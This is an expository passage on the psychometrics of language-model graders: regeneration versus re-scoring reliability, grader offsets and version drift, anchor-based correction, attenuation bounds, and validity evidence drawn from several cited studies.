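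The stories had coefficients of 0.54 with the task fixed and 0.39 with the task free to vary, so they look less reliable than the emails in the first case and more reliable in the second. Fixing the grader, by treating one model as the only grader of interest, would similarly raise the story coefficient from 0.39 to 0.50, based on the published variances. These estimates are rough because they come from 30 students and two tasks of each kind.

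### Offsets and errors tied to particular prompts

To apply this to regeneration, the one-way model needs two more terms:

score = grand mean + prompt effect + grader offset + prompt-by-grader effect + deviation

The prompt-by-grader effect is the grader's extra leniency or strictness towards everything written for one prompt. Let S be the variance of the prompt effects that all graders share, I the variance of the prompt-by-grader effects, A the variance of the offsets, and W the variance within prompts. With only one grader, a study cannot separate S from I, so the between-prompt variance B is really S + I:

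regeneration ICC with one grader = (S + I) / (S + I + W)

If a different grader scored each output, I would count as error:

ICC across graders, ignoring offsets = S / (S + I + W)

ICC across graders, counting offsets = S / (S + I + W + A)

The first formula omits the offset variance A because a single grader's offset adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The next table shows this for the worked example with an ICC of 0.70, along with two errors tied to a single prompt.

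| Change to the scores | Prompt means | MSB | MSW | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 6, 4, 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Every score 2 points lower | 6, 4, 2, 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B's scores 2 points higher | 8, 8, 4, 6 | 11 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Prompt C's scores 2 points higher | 8, 6, 6, 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 |

Suppose prompt B asks for a story set at sea and the grader overrates sea stories by two points. All three regenerated stories get the extra points, and the ICC rises to 0.77. If prompt C, which has the lowest scores, asked for the sea story instead, the same error would hide a real difference and lower the ICC to 0.40. Across many prompts, errors unrelated to the real differences add to the variance between prompts and so raise the ICC.

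### Twelve graders on the same essays

Measuring S, I and A takes several graders that all score the same texts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 language models from four providers and 2,377 student essays. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people scored every essay. One model had no English scores. Otherwise, each model scored each essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7, which is re-scoring rather than regeneration.

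The table gives the ENEM results. The offset is the grader's mean score minus the human mean, on the 1,000-point scale. The last column is the number of scores from the same grader that must be averaged to reach a dependability (a form of re-scoring reliability) of 0.80.

| Grader | Offset | Correlation with human scores | Scores needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 1 |
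| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 1 |

The offsets span 219 points (95% interval 212 to 226), while the correlations with human scores all lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Choosing a grader by correlation would show little difference between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6, although one is slightly lenient and the other scores low by almost a fifth of the scale. On the ASAP essays, the two trained people's average scores differed by at most 1% of the range, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. A range over 11 models is bound to be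 wider than the gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the models' offsets was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

Repeated scoring does not reveal this. Nine of the twelve graders reached a dependability of 0.80 with one score, and the other three reached it with two. Turning sampling off made the scores more repeatable but changed no grader's offset by more than 9 points.

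Every grader scored every essay repeatedly, so Sunkavalli could separate random variation in a grader's scores from that grader's consistent tendency to score particular essays high or low. The CyclicJudge experiment could not separate the two.

| Source of variance in ENEM scores | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their prompts, as all graders see them | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Grader offsets | 4,048 | 16.7% |
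| Graders' reactions to particular essays and prompts | 3,716 | 15.4% |
| Re-scoring by the same grader | 1,877 | 7.8% |

These variances give three different coefficients for a single score. If the same grader scores the essay again, the reliability is (14,552 + 3,716)/20,145 = 0.91. If another grader from the panel scores it and offsets don't matter, the reliability is 14,552/20,145 = 0.72. If the actual number of points matters, it falls to 14,552/24,193 = 0.60. The essays were sampled to ensure a spread of human scores, so all three coefficients would be somewhat lower for a less varied set.

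Based on the same variances, re-scoring can do little about a grader's own reactions. Ignoring offsets, averaging three scores from one grader would raise the coefficient across graders from 0.72 to 0.77, and unlimited re-scoring would raise it only to 0.80. Averaging one score from each of three graders would also take three calls but would raise it to 0.89. This calculation treats the 12 models as a random sample of possible graders, which they are not, because several are versions of the same model.

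Accuracy was worse than repeatability. On three of the four ASAP sets, even the best grader's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained people (0.85 points against 0.63, 0.69 against 0.52, and 3.54 against 1.88). On the fourth set, Qwen3 32B's typical error was slightly smaller than that difference (2.63 against 2.74). On ENEM, Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points even after averaging three scores. Its offset accounts for about 60% of the squared error, and re-scoring would not reduce that part.

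### Hypotheses that failed

Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting the data, and the claim about accuracy was one of several that failed. Another failed hypothesis was that correcting the offsets would reorder a ranking of graders by their agreement with humans. Sixteen pairs of graders swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test was too weak to detect reversals smaller than about 0.11, so offsets could still have a modest effect on such rankings.

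The hypothesis about the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression spills over into its scores for separate criteria, narrowly passed at first, but that comparison used Portuguese essays for the models and English ones for the humans. When the models scored the same English criteria as the humans, none showed more halo than the more affected of the two human graders. Sunkavalli now treats the question as unresolved. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect, so the common practice of requesting all the scores at once is another fixed condition that can affect them.

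### New versions of the same grader

Developers often keep a grader's name in their code while the provider replaces the model behind it. The ENEM scores allow five comparisons between an older and a newer model:

| Change of grader | Change in mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
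| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts are larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so the effect of one update does not predict the effect of another. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would have dropped by 133 points, or about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if their writing had not changed. The study could not separate the effect of changes to the model from the effect of changes to the software that serves it.

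Sunkavalli had expected these shifts in offset to leave a grader's agreement with human scores unchanged. That hypothesis also failed, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. A drop in agreement can therefore be a sign of a new version, but it does not show whether the grader has become stricter or more lenient.

A regeneration study done in one week would miss all of this because every score would come from the same version. Repeating it later may be impossible. The provider withdrew the researcher's access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before the English essays, so that model has no ASAP results.

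### Anchor essays and the human scores behind them

Sunkavalli tested a remedy that uses anchor essays, which people have already scored. The researcher runs the grader on the anchors, calculates its average difference from the human scores and subtracts that difference from its other scores. Without correction, the graders' average error on new ENEM essays was 191 points. Ten anchors reduced it to 167, thirty to 162 and a hundred to 160. Fitting a straight line between the grader's scores and the human ones, which also corrects for a grader that uses too little of the scale, reduced the error to 154 with a hundred anchors. A more flexible method overfitted, and its error was 178.

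Most of the benefit comes from the first few anchors because the anchors are used to estimate only one number. Anchors cannot correct a grader's reactions to particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction with a hundred anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong when judged by the human scores.

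Subtracting a constant also assumes that the grader is equally strict at all levels of quality. On ENEM, the graders averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of that pattern is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human scorer underrated, which a second scorer will tend to rate higher. On ASAP, Sunkavalli could avoid this problem by sorting essays by one person's scores and comparing the models' scores with the other's. Strong essays still lost more than weak ones in two of the four sets, but the pattern was absent in one set and reversed in another.

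Researchers can also use anchors to monitor the grader by re-scoring the same essays with each new version. With 20 essays, a paired test would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100.

The anchors depend on the quality of the human scores. Those for ENEM came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the collection does not record who scored each essay or how many people did. An offset of −189 therefore means that a grader is strict compared with those websites, whose scoring may be lenient. The 219-point span doesn't depend on the human scores, since it compares the graders with one another. Errors in the human scores also lower the correlations. On ASAP, the best graders correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained person, and a second trained person correlated with the first at only 0.62 to 0.77,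 so the figures of about 0.5 on ENEM probably understate how well the models rank essays.

### The wording of the instructions and the scale

An offset can also change with the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the graders from lenient to strict stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For the English rubric, the correlation was only 0.56. Asking for one overall score on the ENEM essays instead of five separate ones changed the graders' offsets by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Anchors scored under one rubric may therefore give the wrong correction under another.

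Messing reports a much smaller effect of wording on the safety benchmark with 141 items and three graders. Wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the estimated average rating, compared with 43.8% for the choice of grader. Another 12.4% came from wording affecting some graders differently from others, which a study with one grader cannot measure. The result also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Messing left out one version of the prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer. Including it and marking the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

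*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out that running the grader repeatedly with one set of instructions can't measure how much the scores depend on the wording of those instructions. It proposes a study that paraphrases the scoring instructions while keeping the responses and checklist fixed, and it warns that three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate.

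Most studies also use only one grading scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They converted the scores to a common range and calculated each grader's ICC across the three scales. The average ICC was 0.96 on moral dilemmas but only 0.74 on MT-Bench's open-ended questions, where the smallest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.48. The graders ran at a temperature of 1, and this ICC does not separate the effect of the scale from ordinary grader noise, so some of the disagreement on MT-Bench might have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

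Li and colleagues also compared the models' average scores with those of 12 graduate students on 150 items. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, with an ICC of 0.85, against 0.81 for 0 to 10 and 0.84 for 0 to 100. These differences are small. The best scale also varied by benchmark, and was 0 to 10 for MT-Bench and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so the data are stronger evidence that the scale can matter than that 0 to 5 is best.

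### Agreement between graders on other tasks

Graders also disagree about tasks that look more objective than essay marking. *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score 200 answers or summaries on each of its metrics. When one grader re-scored an output, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. Between the three graders it was 0.100 to 0.221. The variance between graders was therefore about 5 times as large for the metric with the least disagreement and 17 times as large for the one with the most. *MÖVE* describes the variance as two to four times as large, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations.

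Offsets explain only part of this. Graders that differed only in strictness would still rank the outputs alike, but these graders' rank correlations averaged only 0.43 to 0.68. When judging whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o mini was the strictest of the three on 90% of the outputs. It rejected even answers that matched the reference answer exactly if the source did not state the causal link explicitly, whereas Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Either policy can produce very stable scores, and a public authority might have good reasons to prefer the strict one.

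Agreement tends to be lowest on tasks without a clear right answer. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average score of the six models had a reliability of 0.97 for sentence similarity, 0.63 for MT-Bench and 0.57 for summaries. The average score of the 12 people had a reliability of 0.90 for MT-Bench and 0.93 for summaries, partly because averaging over twice as many raters raises reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single person would have a reliability of about 0.43 on MT-Bench and a single model 0.22, so people still agreed more than models on that task after adjusting for the number of raters.

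More data can make reliance on one grader more misleading. Messing drew samples from 4,676 human-judged comparisons of chatbot answers, calculated the usual 95% confidence interval using one grader and one wording of its instructions, and checked how often that interval contained the average result over three graders and five wordings. It did so about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the result for that particular grader and wording.

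### Whether one fixed grader is enough to compare two systems

Developers who use a single grader have a reasonable reply to all this. They usually want to know whether a new system is better than an old one, and if the same grader scores both, its offset cancels out of the difference. This is correct for the offset. What remains is the grader's particular reaction to each of the things it compares:

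difference in scores = shared difference + (reaction to X − reaction to Y) + noise

The remaining error is large when comparing two single texts. The ENEM variance for graders' reactions to particular essays is 3,471. These reactions add a typical error of √(2 × 3,471), or 83 points, to the difference between two essays on the same prompt, and re-scoring does not reduce it. The differences that all graders share are typically about 166 points, only twice as large as this error.

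Comparing whole systems over many prompts is easier because a grader's reactions to individual texts average out. Its reaction to a system's general style does not. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with 42 systems (14 models under three configurations each) and nine graders, which scored answers from 0 to 5 three times. With one grader and an unlimited number of prompts, the reliability of the systems' scores approaches

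system variance / (system variance + system-by-grader variance)

This limit does not depend on the number of prompts, so adding more cannot raise it. The nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate, and Anand regards the other six as the more realistic panel.

| Source of the prompts | Limit, all nine graders | Limit, six current graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
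| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Prompts chosen to separate systems | 0.75 | 0.93 |

On MT-Bench with all nine graders, the system variance was 0.044. With the limit of 0.60, this implies a system-by-grader variance of about 0.029. The difference between two systems therefore has a typical error of √(2 × 0.029) = 0.24 points, and adding prompts does not reduce it. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the same scale. A single grader's bias toward one system's style could easily be that large.

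The calculation is probably too pessimistic for many of those comparisons, because it treats the two systems as unrelated draws from the 42, while developers often compare two versions of one model. Such versions share most of their traits, so the grader's biases toward them should also partly cancel. They will not cancel if the change between versions affects a trait that raises the grader's scores, such as answer length.

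The instructions also affect this limit. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80 for the same systems, prompts and eight graders. The number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.80 with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3.

The best evidence in favour of a single grader comes from pairwise comparison. Anand had four graders choose between each system's answer and a fixed baseline model's answer, and the limit was 0.986, with an interval from 0.93 to 1. The interval is wide because only 11 systems had complete data, but even its lower end is about as high as the best result for scoring on a scale. In pairwise comparison, the order of the two answers is also a fixed condition. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so a developer has to run both orders.

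A developer who needs scores on a scale can have a second grader score the same outputs and check whether the gap between the systems changes. The second grader should come from a different model family. Among five open models that Anand tested, graders from different families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family. Running the same model through another provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement found between different current models.

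Even graders from different families can share an error. In Anand's data, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the three public benchmarks. If longer answers are no better, adding graders with the same bias toward length would raise the agreement between graders without correcting the scores.

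## From consistent scores to valid scores: the argument step by step

Consistent scores are evidence of quality only if some further assumptions hold. In *An argument-based approach to validity* (1992), the measurement specialist Michael Kane proposes spelling out each inference between a score and the conclusion someone draws from it, and then testing the doubtful ones. For a regeneration study, the argument runs roughly as follows:

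1. The scores agree across regenerated outputs of the same prompt.
2. The scores therefore track something stable.
3. That stable thing is a property of the outputs.
4. The property is the quality that the rubric names.

A high ICC shows that scores agree across regenerated outputs, and a confidence interval well above zero makes it very likely that some stable difference separates the prompts. Neither shows where that difference comes from or whether it is related to quality.

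### Consistent graders that measure the wrong thing

Suppose a bug in the evaluation script sends the grader each prompt without the story. The grader gives every lighthouse story an 8 and every wedding story a 6, whatever the model wrote. Scores for the same prompt never differ, so W is zero and the ICC is 1, but the scores reflect only the prompts. Even without a bug, a grader may have a milder form of this fault if it gives higher scores when the prompt is interesting. To check for it, a researcher can pair each prompt with a story written for a different one. If the scores barely change, they depend very little on the stories.

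A grader that only counts words can also have a very high ICC. Suppose three prompts ask for stories of 300, 500 and 700 words, and the model typically misses the requested length by 30 words. The variance is 40,000 between prompts and 900 within prompts, so the ICC is 0.98. If all three prompts had asked for 500 words, the ICC would be about 0. Length is a real property of the outputs, so the argument holds until its last step.

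Rewarding a single style is a subtler fault. A grader might give ornate prose a 9 and plain prose a 4. If half the prompts ask for gothic tales, which the model writes ornately 95% of the time, and half ask for children's stories, which it writes ornately 5% of the time, the ICC is 0.81. Koo and Li label that "good", but an excellent children's story in plain prose still gets a 4. This could go unnoticed for some time because ornate prose often suits a gothic tale, so half the scores would look reasonable.

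A grader that gives every output a 7 has 100% agreement, but its scores don't distinguish between outputs. B and W are both zero, so the ICC is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, and software may report it as a missing value. A researcher who drops missing values before averaging the ICCs of several criteria would then hide the criterion on which the grader made no distinctions.

### A perfect grader with a low coefficient

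Consistency is not necessary for correct scores either. Suppose the quality of a model's stories varies a lot from one attempt to the next, while the prompts are about equally difficult. The prompt variance is 0.5 and the generation variance is 1.5. A perfect grader gives each story exactly the score it deserves, and gives the same score again if it re-scores the story, so there is no grader noise:

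regeneration ICC = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5 + 0) = 0.25

re-scoring reliability = (0.5 + 1.5) / (0.5 + 1.5 + 0) = 1

This ICC is "poor" by both Koo and Li's labels and Cicchetti's, even though every score is right. A researcher trying to raise the ICC could easily make the grader worse. If the grader gave every story the long-run average score for its prompt, the ICC would rise from 0.25 to 1. But the best and worst stories for a prompt would get the same score, and the correlation between scores and quality would fall from 1 to √(0.5/2.0), or 0.5.

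### The attenuation bound

Reliability does limit validity in one respect, because noise weakens correlations. Let X be the grader's score and Y a criterion, meaning an independent measure of the same quality, such as an expert's score. The true-score model splits X into T + E, and it splits Y in the same way into a true score U and an error F. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they do add to the variances. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

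correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, U) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The correlation between the true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) credits this principle to the psychologist Charles Spearman and uses it to calculate how closely an ideal model could match averaged human ratings.

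In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters' fluency scores for language learners' speech had a reliability of 0.979, so an error-free scorer could correlate with it at up to √0.979, or 0.99. A single trained rater had a reliability of 0.371, so even a rater whose true scores matched the panel's perfectly should correlate with the panel at about √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60. The measured correlation was 0.62. An automated scorer that correlated with the panel at 0.65 would therefore do better than one trained rater but still be far below the 0.99 limit.

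Researchers also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate what it would be without noise. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reliability estimates that are too low inflate the corrected correlations, and it truncates any that fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

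### Which reliability sets the limit

The limit that reliability sets on validity depends on what a score is meant to describe. If it describes a single story, the expert and the grader read the same text, so a weak ending lowers both scores and only grader noise weakens the correlation. The relevant figure is then re-scoring reliability. If the score describes how well the model handles a prompt, differences between the stories it writes for that prompt also weaken the correlation, and the relevant figure is the regeneration ICC.

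The next table applies this to the perfect grader from the earlier example, assuming that the criterion is also free of error.

| What the researcher compares | Reliability that sets the limit | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A story's score with the quality of that story | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One story's score with the long-run quality for its prompt | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The mean score of 12 stories with the long-run quality for their prompt | 0.80 | 0.89 |
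| One story's score with an expert's score for another story from the same prompt | 0.25 on each side | 0.25 |

A low regeneration ICC therefore limits what one output can show about a prompt, but not how valid the scores for single outputs can be. The last row describes an easy mistake to make. If experts score a batch of stories and a developer then regenerates the stories before running the grader, the correlation between the two sets of scores will be 0.25 even though both the experts and the grader are perfect.

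*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a milder version of this effect. People and a panel of graders rated the behaviour of 25 models on traits such as guardedness. When both rated the same 300 outputs, their average guardedness scores for the models correlated at 0.78. When the graders' averages covered all 2,500 outputs, the correlation was 0.63. Part of the drop may be because the researchers chose the 300 outputs to give a wide spread of scores.

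Putting the wrong reliability into the formula can produce a limit that the data exceed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports an internal consistency of 0.522 for Claude's checklist scores. With error-free gold labels, that would limit the scores' correlation with the labels to √0.522, or 0.72, but the actual correlation was 0.921. Internal consistency treats the choice of checklist items as a source of error. The gold labels used the same ten items for each question as Claude's scores did, so the choice of items affected both equally and did not weaken their correlation.

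### Graders that fall far below the limit

Real graders can fall far below this upper bound. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had GPT-2, a very small and old language model, answer 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 for LLaMA (95% interval 0.145 to 0.405) and 0.340 for Qwen (0.178 to 0.491). On average, LLaMA also scored the answers 23 points too high, and Qwen 9.5 points too high.

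Noise can't explain correlations this low. The nine people's average scores had an ICC of 0.996 and the graders almost always repeated their scores, so the highest correlation noise would allow was close to 1. The result depends on the human scores, which agreed unusually well for ratings of open-ended text, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two people.

*How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap with a less reliable criterion. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini rated the clinical reasoning of 21 German medical students from transcripts of their interviews with fictional patients. Each model rated every student twice at each combination of two temperatures and two prompt styles. For most of the eight combinations of model, temperature and prompt style, the ICC across the two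 ratings was between 0.76 and 0.87. Agreement with the human raters was between 0.41 and 0.57 for GPT-4o but below 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini.

The ICC between the two human raters was only 0.45. By the Spearman–Brown formula, their average had a reliability of about 0.62, so a grader with a reliability of 0.80 could correlate with it at up to about 0.70. The small model was well below that. Leniency may explain part of the shortfall, because this ICC counts consistent differences in score level as disagreement. The small model's average score reached almost 3.9 out of 5 in some settings, compared with 3.19 for the human raters. The models also agreed closely with one another, but not with the people, on whether a student's questions suggested specific causes for the symptoms. Jung and colleagues suspect that the models interpreted this criterion differently. If so, the last premise would fail,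 because the scores would track a real property of the transcripts other than the one the rubric names.

### Generative Ontology and "genuine equivalence"

*Generative Ontology* (Cheung, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to design board games. The same model, at temperature 0, grades the designs from 1 to 10 on qualities such as elegance and tension. To test this grader, Cheung had it score ten designs five times each. The ICC for a single score was 0.989 for tension and drama, 0.983 for social interaction and 0.873 for overall fun, but only 0.578 for replayability.

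The text of each design never changed, so these coefficients measure re-scoring reliability. Cheung chose the ten designs to cover a range of fun ratings from 6 to 9, which probably raised the coefficients. Cheung interprets them as evidence that differences in score reflect "genuine quality differences", but re-scoring can only show that the grader scores the same text consistently.

The paper also uses the coefficients to interpret a comparison between 30 generated designs and 20 published games, including Catan and Wingspan. The published games scored significantly higher on five of seven measures. The differences on the other two were small and not significant (8.50 against 8.20 for tension and drama, and 7.20 against 6.93 for social interaction). Cheung concludes that the high ICCs confirm "genuine equivalence" on these two measures and rule out measurement noise.

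The point about noise is largely right. Noise in the scores multiplies a standardised difference by the square root of the reliability. For tension, the reliability is 0.989 and the factor is 0.99, so inconsistent grading did not hide a large difference. The factor for replayability is 0.76, so Cheung is right to treat that measure with more caution.

Equivalence is a much stronger claim than the absence of a significant difference. The published means and effect sizes imply 95% intervals for the advantage of published games of about −0.2 to 0.8 points for tension and −0.5 to 1.1 for social interaction. Both intervals include 0.72 points, the advantage in strategic depth, which Cheung treats as a real gap. To show equivalence, Cheung would have had to choose a margin in advance, such as half a point, and show that the difference is smaller, which neither comparison could do with so few games.

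Even a very narrow interval would show only that the grader's scores were equivalent. If the grader responds to the number of dramatic events in a description, two groups of games could get the same score for tension but feel quite different to play. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that the ICC analysis does not establish validity, that the scores may be consistently biased, and that nobody played the generated games.

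### SpatiaLab and "genuine capability differences"

*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,400 questions about photographs, such as which object is behind another. Models answer each question both as multiple choice and in their own words. To check robustness, the researchers ran two models three times with different seeds. The ICC(3,k), with questions as the targets, was between 0.981 and 0.990. The researchers conclude that the gaps between models reflect "genuine capability differences".

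The coefficient describes the average of three runs. Inverting the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.94 to 0.97 for a single run, which is still very high, so each model gets mostly the same questions right every time. The paper also reports Cronbach's alpha, but its values are identical to the ICCs because the two formulas are algebraically the same, so it adds no separate confirmation. The open-ended ICCs of 0.981 and 0.983 are more informative than the multiple-choice ones because the open-ended runs used a temperature of 0.7. The multiple-choice runs used temperature 0, where a new seed should change very little.

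Accuracy is the relevant evidence for comparing models, since none of these ICCs compares one model with another. In the multiple-choice format, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 51.9% and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 40.8%. Repeated runs of the same model typically differed from their mean by about half a point or less, so rerunning could not close the 11-point gap. The limited number of questions adds a typical error of at most 1.9 points to the difference, so the gap would very probably also appear on new questions of the same kind.

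The same calculation does not support finer comparisons. The two best models in the multiple-choice ranking, at 54.9% and 54.3%, are too close to separate. The paper also compares models on 30 types of task, many with about 50 questions. If two models each get about half of 50 questions right, the difference between them has a typical error of around 10 points. A high ICC does not reduce this error, because it only shows that the models would give similar answers if asked the same 50 questions again.

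Another test in the paper could not have shown that the subsets were too small. Wasi and colleagues drew subsets of 20 and 25 questions and compared the accuracies with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which looks for a consistent difference between paired numbers. The p-value was above 0.05 in all 1,000 trials, which they read as proof that the subsets are large enough. But as the paper defines the test, each trial has only three pairs, one for each run, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value with three pairs is 0.25.

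The paper provides better evidence about the grader elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the open-ended answers as right or wrong against a reference answer, and three people checked 240 of its verdicts. It agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time. Kappa was 0.738 between the grader and the majority, and 0.774 among the three people. The grader's kappa was 1.00 for 3D geometry but only 0.42 for size and scale. These results support using the grader for overall accuracy more than for every category. Gemini was also one of the tested models, so it would have been useful to check the grader's error rate on each model's answers.

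The paper also has some evidence on the separate question of whether the accuracy measures spatial reasoning. Training a small model on 40% of the questions raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 25.6% to an average of 35.7% over five seeds, but its open-ended accuracy rose only from 34.4% to 34.8%. If both formats measured the same ability, the two scores should have risen together, so part of the multiple-choice gain probably came from getting better at the format. However, the trained model also improved by 5 to 12 points on three other spatial benchmarks.

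### What counts as evidence of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish four kinds of validity study. Predictive studies compare test scores with a criterion measured later, and concurrent studies compare them with one measured at about the same time. Content studies check whether the test covers its intended subject. Construct studies are for qualities that no single criterion fully defines, such as anxiety or, for a grader, originality. In these studies, researchers derive predictions from a theory of the quality and check whether the scores match them.

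Later writers held that validity depends on how a score is used. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* cites Kane, and Samuel Messick's *Validity of test interpretation and use* (1990), for the view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. A grader that scores too high or too low by a steady amount, like most of those in Sunkavalli's essay study, may be valid for ranking essays but invalid for applying a pass mark.

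**Comparison with a criterion.** Cronbach and Meehl describe an investigator who gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same subjects and calculates the correlation between the two. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared automated graders with medical experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, so a good result on one medical task is weak evidence about another.

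The criterion has to be reliable too. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), three people rated models' interpretations of what speakers had said, and a single rating had an ICC of only 0.492 to 0.545. Even an error-free grader's correlation with a single rating would be limited to between 0.70 and 0.74. The study used the average of the three ratings, which raises the limit to between 0.86 and 0.88.

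A grader can correlate strongly with human scores without using the outputs at all. Suppose the prompt variance is 1.5 and the generation variance is 0.5. A grader that gives every output its prompt's average quality would correlate with perfect human scores at √(1.5/2.0), or 0.87. Calculating the correlation separately within each prompt reveals the problem, because the grader's scores never vary within a prompt. This check requires several human-scored outputs per prompt, which many validation sets lack.

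The **known-groups** method compares groups that should differ in the quality for reasons independent of the grader. Cheung's published games could serve as the higher-quality group, since years of playtesting and public success suggest that they are better than a language model's first drafts. The grader did score them higher, but the designs include each game's title, so Catan's reputation may have raised its score. The published games also had more types of component, 11.6 on average against 7.8. Changing the titles and matching the number of component types would make the test stronger. The same comparison cannot both validate the grader and measure how far the generated games fall short, because using it for validation assumes that they do fall short.

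One way to test whether a score is valid is to edit outputs in ways that have a known effect on the quality being scored. The score should change when an edit changes that quality and stay the same when it doesn't. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these properties sensitivity and invariance. A grader that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, so it would pass a test that measured only invariance.

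The researchers tested seven language models as graders of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits exaggerated a claim, for example by removing "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Others changed only the formatting, word order or tone. Three people labelled every pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited, and the researchers kept only edits whose effect the majority confirmed. They set a cut-off for each grader so that it passed at least 90% of the invariance tests. At those cut-offs, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits on average, but changed for only 31.9% of the exaggerations. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, but missed 44% of the exaggerations. Removing a hedge such as "may" was the hardest change to detect, and the graders caught 21% of these edits.

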